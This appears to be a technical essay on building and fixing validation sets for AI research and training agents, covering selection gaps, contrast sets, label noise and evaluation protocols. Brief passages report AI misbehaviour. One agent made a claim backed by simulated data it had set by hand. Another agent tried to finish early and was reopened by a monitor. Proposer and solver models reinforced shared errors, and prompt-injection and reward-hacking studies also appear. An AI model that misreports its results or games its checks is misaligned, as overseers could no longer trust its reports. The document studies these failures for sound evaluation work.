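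A more recent comparison shows how much the selection gap depends on the way the agent searches. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on 29 of the MLE-bench tasks for 24 hours each and compared five ways of organising the work. The figures are percentiles, the share of human leaderboard entries that the submission would have beaten.

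| Search method | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Selection gap (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8–3.2) |
| Always improve the latest attempt | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4–2.9) |
| Always improve the best attempt | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0–5.1) |
| Balance good and little-tried attempts | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5–5.4) |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3–9.6) |

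The best candidates from the continuous session and the independent attempts scored almost the same, at 71.2 and 71.0. But the submissions they chose were five points apart, so nearly all of the difference came from selection. Adaptive reuse can't explain the independent attempts' large gap, because those attempts share no feedback.

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in the validation sets. An agent in one long session usually keeps the same validation set throughout, so its scores are comparable. Independent attempts each design their own, so the program ranks scores that aren't comparable. An attempt could win just because its validation set happened to be easy.

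Brilliantov and colleagues present this as an untested hypothesis, and their own attempts to reduce the gap give it mixed support. In 12-hour runs, independent attempts had a gap of 5.4 points. The gap fell to 2.0 when all attempts started from a shared workspace with a common validation procedure. It fell only to 4.5 when the researchers instead prepared one hidden validation split for all attempts, which should also have made scores comparable. They warn that the experiment has too little statistical power for strong conclusions.

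The smaller gap did not improve the result either. With the shared workspace, the chosen submissions reached the 61.2nd percentile, compared with 62.6 for fully independent attempts. The best available candidate also fell, from 68.0 to 63.3, perhaps because a common starting point made the attempts more alike. A search can have a small selection gap simply because its candidates perform about equally well.

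Adding agents did not solve the selection problem either. On a harder subset of 14 tasks, running three sessions in parallel raised the best available percentile from 69.3 to 71.8, but the selection gap grew from 2.8 to 4.0 points. When the three agents could also message each other, the gap was 9.7 points and the chosen submissions were worse than a single agent's, for reasons the study doesn't establish.

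Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, measured how often the validation score identifies the better of two solutions. They formed 18,438 pairs from 895 solutions that agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks, leaving out pairs with no clear winner. The solution with the better validation score also had the better test score in 72.2% of pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a language model that read the code and a description of the data, without running anything, was right 61.5% of the time.

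If the scores followed a normal distribution, 72.2% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.64 between validation and test scores within a task. That correlation is useful, but an agent loop that compares its candidates this way would keep the wrong one more than a quarter of the time. Zheng and colleagues blame overfitting to the validation data and differences between the validation and test data, but don't separate the two. Differences between the agents' own validation splits may also have contributed, as in the previous study.

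Noise is a further candidate. *AIRA₂* (2026), for instance, traces the decline that earlier studies saw in long searches to noisy evaluation.

### Small gaps can still swallow small gains

MLE-bench does not show how agents would do with a validation procedure that they can't change. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six agents on 18 research tasks, such as making image classifiers more robust or making a model forget part of its training data. Each agent had 100 steps per run, saw only validation results and could not change the evaluation code. At the end, the benchmark's software ran the candidate with the best validation score once on a test set.

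Zou and colleagues express each improvement over the starting point as a share of the metric's full range, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% counts as 0.05. The average improvement on the test set ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the agent. The average difference between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, roughly 13% to 30% of the improvement.

These are absolute differences, so a test result better than the validation result also counts as a gap. Zou and colleagues also define a signed gap, the validation improvement minus the test improvement, but they average only the absolute one. If the signed gaps averaged zero, the differences would be noise. A clearly positive average would point to overfitting or to harder test data. (They interpret a negative gap as a sign of harder test data, which seems backwards.) The absolute averages therefore limit how large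 any overfitting could be, but they don't show that any occurred.

For one of the six agents, which uses the keep-or-revert rule of Karpathy's autoresearch, the gap was larger relative to the improvement on tasks where the agents found improvements less easily. On the nine tasks where improvements came easily, its average test improvement was 0.349 and its average gap was 0.044, about an eighth of the improvement. On the other nine, the average gap was only 0.023, but the average improvement was just 0.035, so the gap was about two thirds of the improvement.

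Selection bias should produce this pattern when candidates differ little in quality. On the nine harder tasks, runs with larger gaps also tended to have smaller test improvements. The correlation was weak (−0.18) and partly automatic, since a poor test result widens the gap. But a developer who looks only at the size of the gap would consider the harder tasks safer, even though scores on those tasks are the weakest evidence of whether the agent achieved anything.

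### Overfitting to a whole benchmark

A candidate whose score carries over to new items of much the same kind can still fail on the task that the benchmark is meant to represent. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examined this problem using agents that develop training recipes to correct faults in other models. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

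According to *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, an analysis on yage.ai, five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared a leaderboard. They proposed recipes, trained small models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and received scores on three to five public benchmarks, which served as the validation set. Another benchmark served as a test set, and file permissions kept the agents from accessing it.

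Anthropic reports that the agents found a fix for all ten faults, and that the best methods also worked in three checks outside the search:

- on the withheld benchmarks;
- in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long adversarial conversations with a model;
- on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained.

According to the yage.ai analysis, the top recipe on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten faults. This is good evidence that the improvements were real, but an untrained model is easy to beat, and the result doesn't show how much of the validation gain carried over. The withheld benchmark also stopped being a pure test set, because the researchers used it to choose among the leading recipes before they ran Petri and tried the larger models. Of the checks on the small models, only Petri played no part in choosing a recipe.

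In a smaller experiment, a group of agents tried to protect a model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. The agents optimised for a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, and their best recipe closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and the best possible score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same recipe closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means that the model scored worse than before training.

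The researchers concluded that the recipe had adapted to surface features of the benchmark rather than memorised particular questions. The problem showed up only on examples from a different source. A test set drawn at random from the same benchmark would share those features, so it would probably have confirmed the 70.9%. The rebuilding check might also have missed the problem, since a recipe that suits one benchmark's style can be short and easy to reproduce.

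### Where the gaps become large

Access to the validation items has the largest effect in these studies. Claude's validation and test scores stayed close for hundreds of rounds when it saw only numbers, but diverged when it could open the files and was told to maximise the score. The instructions may explain part of the change, but every trick the agents used required the files.

A mismatch between the validation data and the real task can do comparable damage even when the agent breaks no rules. Bertran and colleagues mostly split one pool of examples at random, which is the most favourable case. The prompt-injection recipe failed when the attacks came in a different format. Shin's economics agents also lost much of their advantage in a later period, after running fewer experiments than some of the explorers did.

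The size of the validation set matters mainly relative to the improvement the agent is trying to detect. If the validation score overstates performance by two points, that matters little after a gain of 35 points but accounts for most of a gain of three. Scoring every candidate on the same validation set probably helps too, though the evidence comes mostly from one underpowered experiment. The number of rounds seems to matter less than worst-case theory suggests, at least when the set is large and the agent sees only scores.

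Pioneer Agent's setup falls between the two experiments by Bertran and colleagues, and neither covers it. The agent does not train on validation items, but it reads the ones its models get wrong. The validation set it assembles for a custom task may also leave out the difficult inputs, in which case scores will be high however carefully the agent keeps the set separate from the training data.

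## Building slices for positive, negative and boundary cases

Pioneer Agent guards against an easy validation set by building it from three slices, each holding one kind of case:

- Positive cases are inputs with their correct outputs. Together they cover every label the model can give, or every type of name it should extract.
- Negative cases are inputs that should trigger no label at all.
- Boundary cases are confusable pairs, inputs that look alike but need different answers.

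Text generation has no labels to trigger, so Atreja and colleagues use different slices for negative and boundary cases. Adversarial inputs, such as ill-posed questions and requests outside the model's domain, replace negative cases. Problems that need several steps of reasoning, or careful handling of an edge case, replace boundary cases. The second replacement is only a rough match, because a multistep problem may be hard even if no small change to it would alter the answer.

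### What each slice exposes

Pioneer Agent repaired a deployed model that sorted requests to a virtual assistant into 30 intents and got 84.9% of 2,999 right. The model failed most often on "change user name", with 58 failures, and in 39 of them it chose the catch-all "what can I ask you". Atreja and colleagues suspect that it had seen too few examples of this intent. Positive cases reveal such gaps, as long as every label has enough of them.

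The other model, which extracted names from text, made 11,367 false detections and missed 1,890 names. It often marked names in passages that had none, an error that a validation set with a name in every passage could not have shown.

The assistant model also confused "change language" with "translate", with 25 failures in each direction. These 50 requests are only 1.7% of the total, so if all 2,999 requests served as a validation set, a model that failed only on these 50 would score 98.3% and pass a 0.96 gate. A slice of boundary cases would reveal the confusion, because the model would misread about a quarter of the requests for these two intents if the 30 intents are about equally common.

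A model can easily pass two slices and fail the third. Suppose it has learned to answer "change language" when a request contains "switch" or "speak", "translate" when a request only names a language, and nothing otherwise. It will get most ordinary requests right, because people tend to use those words, and it will ignore a question about the weather. But it will mistake "Put your replies into Italian", a boundary case, for a translation request. A model that always picks some label may do well on positive and boundary cases, but it fails every negative one.

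### Near-misses and minimal edits

The Agent Skills guide *Optimizing skill descriptions* covers a simple version of the design problem, with a single label. A skill is a package of instructions that an AI agent loads when a request requires them. At first the agent sees only the skill's name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, so a developer or another agent tunes the description against queries that should or should not trigger the skill.

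The guide recommends varying the should-trigger queries in how formal they are, whether they name the subject outright, how much detail they give, and how many steps the task has. The most useful queries are those where the skill would help but the wording doesn't make that obvious.

The most valuable should-not-trigger queries are near-misses, which share words or ideas with the skill but need something else. For a skill that analyses CSV files (plain-text tables), "Write a fibonacci function" tests nothing. Good near-misses would be requests to update the formulas in an Excel budget or to write a script that loads a CSV file into a database. With a single label, near-misses are the boundary cases, because a small change to the request would make the skill the right choice.

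*Skills Know Their Neighbors* (2026) offers a systematic way to find near-misses in a large library of skills. The method collects queries that belong to the skills most easily confused with the target skill, then removes any that the target skill should also handle.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to items from ten existing test sets, usually so that the correct answer changed. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set only if it gets every version right. If an edit changes the correct answer, a model that gives the original's correct answer to both versions gets half of a two-item set right but has a consistency of zero.

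These results are dated because they come from models of the BERT generation. Accuracy on a reading test called DROP fell from 79.9% to 54.2%, and consistency was 39.0%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. People scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a model's faults but can't show that it has none, since a model that passes one pair may still fail the next.

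Three years later, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to safety training. It contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe contrasts, such as how to kill a person. Both sets are necessary because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the safe prompts. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. An early Mistral model refused almost none of them, but it also complied with more unsafe requests than any other model tested.

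Researchers still use XSTest, and recent models can pass one half of it while failing the other. The model in *Safe Transformer* (2026) refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026) answered every safe prompt but refused only 58.57% of the unsafe ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026) also reports the two halves separately. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), a successor to XSTest, has 580 single prompts and adds multi-turn conversations.

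*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a newer variant of contrast sets, with 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In a typical pair, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns the same slur. Two simple classifiers had similar accuracy (82.5% and 84.7%), but the first got both sentences right in 58.9% of pairs and the second in 71.2%.

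A frontier language model's answers matched every label, and Yadav and Bhardwaj treat this as independent confirmation that the labels are correct. But they also call the model an "author-model", and if it helped write the sentences, its agreement is much weaker evidence for the labels.

*Right Family, Wrong Skill* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that search a library for the right skill. Each query had a skill that fit and a sibling that served the same purpose but broke a requirement, for instance by returning a map without the distances the user asked for. Four public systems put the right skill in their top three results for 90–94% of queries. In 34–39% of cases, however, the conflicting sibling was also in the top three, which a score that counts only successful finds would not show.

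### A small set for one confused pair

The steps below build a validation set for only two labels, "change language" and "translate", so a negative case is any request that should get neither.

1. Write the rule. "Change language" means that the user wants the assistant itself to use another language from now on. "Translate" means that the user wants particular words in another language. The rule should settle awkward requests in advance. "Say that again in Spanish" concerns one sentence, so it counts as "translate".

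2. Collect positives across phrasings. "Switch to Spanish" states the wish outright, while "my mum only speaks Polish, can you talk to her?" implies it. The slice needs both kinds for each label, along with typos, fragments and long messages that mention the wish in passing.

3. Draw negatives from real traffic. A random sample of other requests shows how often the model would trigger by mistake in use. Near-misses, such as "How long does it take to learn Korean?", show what sets it off. agent-exam's *Trigger evals*, the guide to a testing tool for skills, warns that prompts by one author tend to look alike. It prefers real transcripts, then additions by a second author, and then variants written by a language model.

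4. Make minimal-edit pairs at the boundary. "Put my reply into Italian" asks for a translation, and "Put your replies into Italian" asks for a change of language. "Say this in French" and "Say everything in French" differ in the same way. Each pair also needs a paraphrase that leaves the answer unchanged, such as "Tell me this in French". *LexFlip* (2026), which applies small edits to legal texts, names the lack of such a control as one of its own limitations. Without it, a model that reacts to any change in wording can look as if it understood the edit.

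5. Have someone else check the labels. The checker applies the rule to every item without seeing the intended answer, and notes any item for which two answers would be right.

6. Remove near-duplicates. Ten versions of "How do I say hello in X?" are closer to one test than to ten.

7. Freeze the set. Save the items, the labels and the scorer before the first training run, and treat any later change as a new version.

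The fourth step is to make the telltale words equally common under both labels. Yadav and Bhardwaj confirmed that the rule "contains a slur, so misogynistic" was right for exactly half of their sentences with slurs. This check matters because a rule that only looked for placeholders scored 100% on an older public data set in which slurs had been replaced with placeholders. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) controls for vocabulary by pairing two prompts about the same event, one asking the model to explain it and the other asking it to argue for a side.

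The label check in the fifth step nearly always finds problems. Ding and colleagues gave two language models 96 of their 890 skill pairs with the labels hidden, showing each pair in both orders. The models agreed with every label for 88 pairs. A review of the other eight found two real errors, and a search for similar mistakes across the whole benchmark found three more. *The Router Within* (2026) describes a library with two skills that had the same name and purpose. The labels accepted only one of them, so a system that chose the other lost the point.

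A few wrong labels matter more as models improve. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found that once systems pass 90%, noise in the test labels determines their ranking. If 4% of the labels are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 96% and fails a gate that requires more than 96%. In one Pioneer Agent case, one of the assistant model's three remaining failures after retraining was a question about the weather that the data set labelled as a question about replacement cards.

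Duplicates can do as much damage as wrong labels. The older Hinglish data set had 500 comments but only 150 distinct texts, built from 61 templates. When Yadav and Bhardwaj split it at random, simple classifiers scored almost perfectly. When they kept all comments from the same template on one side of the split, the scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.93 out of 1. For the same reason, both halves of a minimal-edit pair belong on the same side.

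The pair in this example was chosen because one particular model confused the two. Gardner and colleagues accept a brief look at a model's errors to decide which distinctions to test, but they advise against consulting a model while writing the items, since the set would then reflect that model's quirks. Pioneer Agent's production mode relies on a model's errors more than they recommend, because its evaluation set consists entirely of requests that the old model got wrong.

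### How the mix decides the verdict

Suppose a model scores 99% on positive cases, 99% on negative cases and 78% on boundary cases. If the slices are equally large, the pooled score is 92%, and the model fails a 96% gate. If the set is 80% positive, 15% negative and 5% boundary cases, the same model scores 98% and passes.

Both figures are correct. If real traffic has the 80/15/5 mix, 98% is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right in use. But boundary cases affect that figure so little that the model would still pass if its score on them fell to 40%. With the other two slices at 99%, a boundary score of 78% blocks the model only if boundary cases make up at least a seventh of the set. The mix therefore partly determines whether the model passes. In Pioneer Agent, the agent chooses the mix and applies one gate to all three slices together.

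Ding and colleagues' results also depend on the mix of queries. The conflicting skill appeared in the top-three list for 74–88% of queries from existing tasks, but for only 10–12% of controlled queries about kinds of evidence. The overall figure was 34–39% because 774 of the 1,235 queries were controlled.

Scoring slices separately requires enough items in each. To measure an accuracy *p* to within ±*d* with 95% confidence takes about

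*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

items. For *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.03, that is 384, or 1,152 for three slices. A random sample of traffic with 5% boundary cases would have to contain about 7,700 requests to include 384 of them. It is much cheaper to collect boundary cases deliberately, score them on their own, and weight the slices by their real frequency when someone needs an estimate of everyday accuracy. The two halves of a minimal-edit pair are not independent, so it is safer to count pairs than single items.

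The Agent Skills guide suggests a far smaller set of about 20 queries, 8 to 10 of each kind, with 60% for finding failures and 40% for validation. With 8 validation queries, each one moves the score by 12.5 percentage points. A description that fails half the time has only a 0.4% chance of passing all eight, so the set catches gross faults. But a description with a true pass rate of 80% has a 17% chance of a perfect score. Over five independent tries, the number of rounds the guide describes as usually enough, the chance of at least one perfect score rises to 60%.

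The guide also recommends running each query three times and counting a should-trigger query as passed if the skill loads in more than half of the runs. This reduces the effect of the agent's randomness on the results, but it can't make up for having only eight queries. The guide sensibly advises writing 5 to 10 fresh queries at the end, which serve as a small test set.

### One gate or three

A separate gate for each slice would stop the model with the 78% boundary score, whatever the mix of cases. But separate gates also give a good model more chances to fail by bad luck. With 400 items per slice, a model with a true accuracy of 97% on every slice passes a pooled gate of 0.96 about 97% of the time. It passes the same gate on a given slice about 85% of the time, and on all three about 61% of the time.

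Lowering the gates slightly fixes most of this. With a gate of 0.94 on each slice, the good model passes all three more than 99% of the time, while a model with a true boundary accuracy of 90% passes less than 1% of the time. The gates can also differ between slices. In a bank's assistant, missing some balance requests is more tolerable than confusing "block my card" with "replace my card".

Pooled scores can miss a nearly complete failure. *SkillSeam* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced clear yes-or-no conditions in skill descriptions with vague wording. The number of tasks in which skills conflicted rose from 3 to 30 out of 32, but accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. An average over a single slice can also hide changes. In *perturber* (2026), a study of small edits to test questions, swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers per model but left each model's accuracy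 almost unchanged, because the swaps accidentally fixed about as many answers as they broke. Comparing two candidates item by item would reveal these changes.

### A case where the slices overruled the score

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) gives an example from climate science, in which an agent was improving the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn, so an obvious fix was to add a term that reduces predicted fire. That raises the overall score, but it can also reduce predicted fire in boreal forests, which do burn.

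In one run, the agent produced a stronger and a gentler version of the same idea:

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The decision came from a separate program that monitors the agent and asks a language model to judge each serious candidate region by region. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the agent should not make this decision, because the misleading number is the one it is trying to raise. The agent's prompt already required regional checks, but in a run without the monitor, the agent found a real improvement and still made results worse in the boreal regions. A prompt also can't reopen a run after the agent has stopped, as the monitor did when the agent tried to finish early.

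The two overall scores differ by 0.0007, which is within noise, so they are effectively tied. A loop that always keeps the highest score would have kept the damaging candidate. Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as one clean instance and don't estimate how often it happens. The judge had a separate role from the agent, but both were GPT-5.5, so its knowledge was not independent. A fixed rule that no region may lose more than 0.05 would have made the same choice without a judge. Someone would still need to pick the regions beforehand, and the agent never saw the groupings used here, so it could not tune for them.

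### When the agent writes its own exam

On a custom task, Pioneer Agent builds both the training set and the validation set itself. If it wrongly treats "Say that again in Spanish" as a request to change the language, the mistake can end up in both sets. The trained model learns the error and is scored as correct for repeating it. Keeping the two sets separate does not prevent this, because the same mistake can enter both without any shared items.

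In an extreme example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a research agent claimed that a city-planning exercise could reveal students' misconceptions about geography, and supported the claim with a score of about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The score came from simulated data in which the agent had set the strength of the effect by hand.

When some labels are wrong, a validation score has three parts:

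score = true accuracy + false agreement − lost credit

False agreement is the share of items on which the model and the label are wrong in the same way. Lost credit is the share on which the model is right and the label is wrong. Label errors unrelated to the model's own errors mostly cause lost credit, which lowers a good model's score, while errors that the examiner and the model share cause false agreement, which raises it.

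*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these parts in a system called Dr. Zero, where a proposer model writes questions and answers from source documents and a solver model trains on them. The proposer earns a reward when some but not all of the solver's five attempts at a question match the proposer's own answer. After the runs, Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check the saved answers against the source documents, so its verdicts did not affect training. It reached a verdict on about 86% of the answers.

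False agreement rose from at most 0.4% in the first of three rounds to 6.1% in the third for a solver with 4 billion parameters, and to 8.8% for one with 9 billion. Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating, but stress that the term does not imply deliberate coordination. A wrong answer trains the solver to repeat the error on later questions from the same document. The repeated error counts as success, so the proposer learns to write more questions of that kind.

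Their remedy, CrossFit, works as follows:

1. Assign every source document permanently to group A or group B.
2. Train one extra solver only on questions from A, and another only on questions from B.
3. Score new questions from A with the solver trained on B, and the reverse.
4. Reward the proposer according to these scores. The main solver still trains on everything.

The table gives averages for the third round, in percent. "Agreement" is the score that the system itself sees.

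| Solver and method | Agreement | True accuracy | False agreement | Lost credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion, standard | 71.0 | 66.9 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 billion, CrossFit | 67.9 | 68.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 9 billion, standard | 75.2 | 68.9 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| 9 billion, CrossFit | 70.9 | 71.2 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The internal score was 4 to 6 points too high in the standard system and slightly too low with CrossFit. With CrossFit, average accuracy on seven outside question-answering benchmarks also rose, from 40.0% to 48.8% for the smaller solver and from 42.8% to 51.2% for the larger one.

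Having the model check its own work helped much less. Chen and colleagues asked the model each question six times, three with the source document and three without, and kept only the questions on which the two majority answers agreed. False agreement fell only to 5.7% and 7.2%, and computation rose by about 90%, compared with 72–79% for CrossFit.

To find out which part of CrossFit mattered, they also scored a fixed set of 3,000 questions with differently trained solvers. Standard feedback gave false agreement of 5.8% and 7.3%. Splitting the questions at random between two solvers lowered it only to 5.0% and 6.2%, because questions from the same document still went to both solvers. Splitting by document lowered it to 0.4% and 0.1%.

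Chen and colleagues studied a training reward that drifted over the rounds, which a fixed validation set can't do. The lesson about sources should still apply. An agent that builds both the training and validation sets can assign each document, customer or conversation to one of them before it writes any items. If the agent misunderstands the rule itself, it would still make the same mistake in both sets. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their two solvers can share errors from their original training.

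Tests written by a model do not always favour that model. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote the programs that checked solutions and was also one of the eight models under test. Compared with the original tests, its checks raised its own success rate by 28.3 points and that of Grok 4.5, an unrelated model, by 29.4. This is decent evidence that the checks did not favour Claude Fable 5, although a comparison between models can't reveal an error that all eight share.

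The surest protection is to have people write and label the boundary cases, where a misunderstood rule does the most harm. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edited example for most tasks, so 384 cases would take 6 to 19 hours. That would cost roughly $1,000 to $2,900 at the $150 an hour that Atreja and colleagues assume for an engineer, while an entire Pioneer Agent run costs $3 to $55. A slice of 96 cases would cost a quarter as much and measure boundary accuracy to within about six points, which would be enough to detect the model that scored 78%.

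## What must stay fixed, and when to change it

Pioneer Agent builds its validation set before training and holds it fixed from then on. But fixed items alone don't make scores comparable, because a score also depends on the labels, on the code that checks the answers, and sometimes on another model's judgement. A stricter definition is that a validation set is fixed if an unchanged candidate would get the same score at any point in the search. That requires all of the following to stay the same:

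| Part | What can happen if it changes |
| --- | --- |
| Items | The agent can raise the score by removing hard inputs or adding easy ones. |
| Labels | The agent can turn a wrong answer into a right one by relabelling the item. |
| Split | Some candidates get easier validation items than others. |
| Scorer | A looser rule for reading answers, such as accepting "(B)" as well as "B", looks like a better model. |
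| Judge model and its prompt | A more lenient judge raises the score of every later candidate. |
| Random seeds | The agent can rerun a candidate until it gets a lucky score. |
| Gate | The agent can accept a candidate that would have failed. |

Changes to the judge are easy to miss, since a company can update a hosted model without changing its name. In production mode, Pioneer Agent stores the judge model, its prompt and its criteria with each logged answer, then evaluates the retrained model the same way. Developers can also rescore one unchanged candidate periodically. If its score moves by more than the randomness in its outputs can explain, something in the measurement has changed.

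When fixing the seeds, it is better to train every candidate on the same short list and average the scores than to use only one seed. If randomness in training typically moves a score by one point, an agent that reports the best score from ten seeds will make its recipe look about 1.5 points better than it is.

The agent may change settings that ship with the model, because they are part of the candidate being evaluated. When Pioneer Agent repaired the model that extracts names, it raised the minimum probability for reporting a name from the usual 0.5 to 0.99. That is legitimate as long as the deployed model uses 0.99 too. In another run, a fault in the evaluation reduced measured accuracy to 11% by leaving out the system prompt that the model needed.

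Atreja and colleagues are less strict in their formal description of the search. They include the evaluation method in the learning strategy *S*, which the agent may vary, so the agent could in principle compare two configurations scored in different ways. But they report only one method per benchmark, so there is no sign that this happened.

### Comparing two candidates on the same items

Fixed items also make comparisons more precise. If candidates A and B each got about 90% right on separate random samples of 500 validation items, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.9 percentage points.

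When models A and B answer the same *n* items, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. If A alone gets *a* items right and B alone gets *b* right, B leads by (*b* − *a*)/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*a* + *b*)/*n*. With 500 items and 30 such disagreements, the standard error is √30/500, or 1.1 percentage points. Separate samples would have to be three times as large to be equally precise.

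If B is right on 20 of the 30 disagreements and A on the other 10, B leads by two points. If the candidates were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and B would do at least this well 4.9% of the time. If they were also scored on separate samples, B would lead by at least two points about 15% of the time.

Pioneer Agent could use this calculation to decide when to undo a change, instead of undoing one after every drop. A drop of two correct answers might mean that the change broke two and fixed none, or that it broke 16 and fixed 14, and neither is strong evidence of harm. Undoing a change only when it has broken clearly more answers than it fixed would preserve more harmless changes, but also a few slightly harmful ones. Pairing still doesn't correct for choosing the best of many candidates.

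### A fixed protocol in long searches

Toledo and colleagues, among others, had found that agents' results on machine-learning competitions can get worse when a search runs for longer. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested whether a stricter evaluation would prevent this. AIRA2 is a system from Meta in which eight agents work in parallel, each with its own GPU, and modify or combine earlier solutions. It ran on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions for 72 hours, three times each. The evaluation worked as follows:

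1. Before the search, the researchers split the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for steering the search and 10% for the final choice. They made this split once and used it in every run.
2. The agents could read the training examples, but not the labels of the other 20%.
3. When an agent submitted a solution, a separate program ran it in another container and returned only its score on the search portion.
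4. After the search, the program chose the winner by its score on the final 10%, which had played no part until then.
5. The competition's own test set gave the reported result.

Both 10% portions are validation sets, one for steering and one for choosing. For comparison, the researchers also ran the system without this protocol, letting the agents make their own validation splits and report their own scores, as in earlier systems. The table gives the average percentile on the human leaderboard, with standard errors between 3.4 and 4.3 points.

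| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The system therefore scored 15.0 points higher with the protocol after 24 hours, and 19.7 points higher after 72. (The paper's text gives smaller gains, of 13.0 and 18.4.) Two more days of computing improved the system only when it used the protocol, even though it then never trained on a fifth of the labelled data.

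After 24 hours, 32.2% of runs with the protocol had won a gold medal, only slightly more than the 30.7% without it. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from runs that would otherwise have ended badly.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one way this can happen. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, an agent stored the correct outcomes as words but configured the scoring function for numbers. The function then returned an error of zero, the best possible score, for any predictions. A search that relies on such a score will keep that solution as its best indefinitely.

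They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the validation data, caused the decline in earlier studies. If the agents had been overfitting to the search portion, choosing the winner by its score on that portion should have given worse test results as the search went on. Test results kept improving instead, and choosing by the unseen 10% made only a marginal difference.

This is good evidence that these agents did not overfit much to a fixed set with hidden labels. It is weaker evidence that noise explains the earlier decline, because removing the protocol removed several safeguards at once. The chatbot example was a bug that a fixed split would not have prevented. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiment, a common hidden split did little on its own to close the selection gap. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also acknowledge that real overfitting may appear once agents get more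 computing power.

A fixed scorer can also score every candidate wrongly. Before freezing the scorer, developers can test it on a file of random answers and a file of correct ones. The random answers would have exposed the chatbot bug in seconds.

### The case for changing the split

Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* that little evidence supports the usual advice to keep the split fixed. They compared a fixed split with reshuffling, which randomly divides the same examples into training and validation sets again for each new candidate.

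With a fixed validation set, chance affects the scores of similar candidates in similar ways. Suppose low learning rates are best, but the validation items happen to favour high ones. Every good candidate then looks worse than it is, and a bad one wins. If each candidate is scored on its own validation items, at least one good candidate will probably get items that favour it. Nagler and colleagues describe this as hedging.

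Reshuffling doesn't make any single score more accurate. With 80/20 splits, two candidates' validation sets share a fifth of their items on average, so the covariance of their errors falls to about a fifth of its value under a fixed split. Bad candidates also get more chances to win by luck. In theory, reshuffling helps when many candidates are almost equally good and their errors are only weakly correlated, but hurts when the best candidates clearly stand out or when errors are so similar that they cancel in a comparison, as they largely did for A and B.

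Nagler and colleagues tested this on yes/no tasks with 500 to 5,000 examples in tables, trying 500 candidates per run. They measured performance mainly by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They found that:

- reshuffling a single split gave substantially better test results than keeping it fixed, and about the same as fixed five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models per candidate;
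- reshuffling the folds in cross-validation made little difference, since every example already serves for validation once;
- reshuffling usually did harm on small data sets when the measure was log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The benefit also appeared with Bayesian optimisation, where earlier scores influence later candidates, although the theory covers only a fixed list of candidates.

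Schneider and colleagues later reanalysed these runs. With a single split and ROC AUC, reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning by about 23% and brought the chosen candidate's test score 0.6 points closer to the best in its run. But the gap between validation and test scores grew by 5.5 points. When the errors in many scores are less alike, the highest score overstates true performance by more, so reshuffling can lead to a better model with a less believable validation score. Across all measures and ways of splitting, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning.

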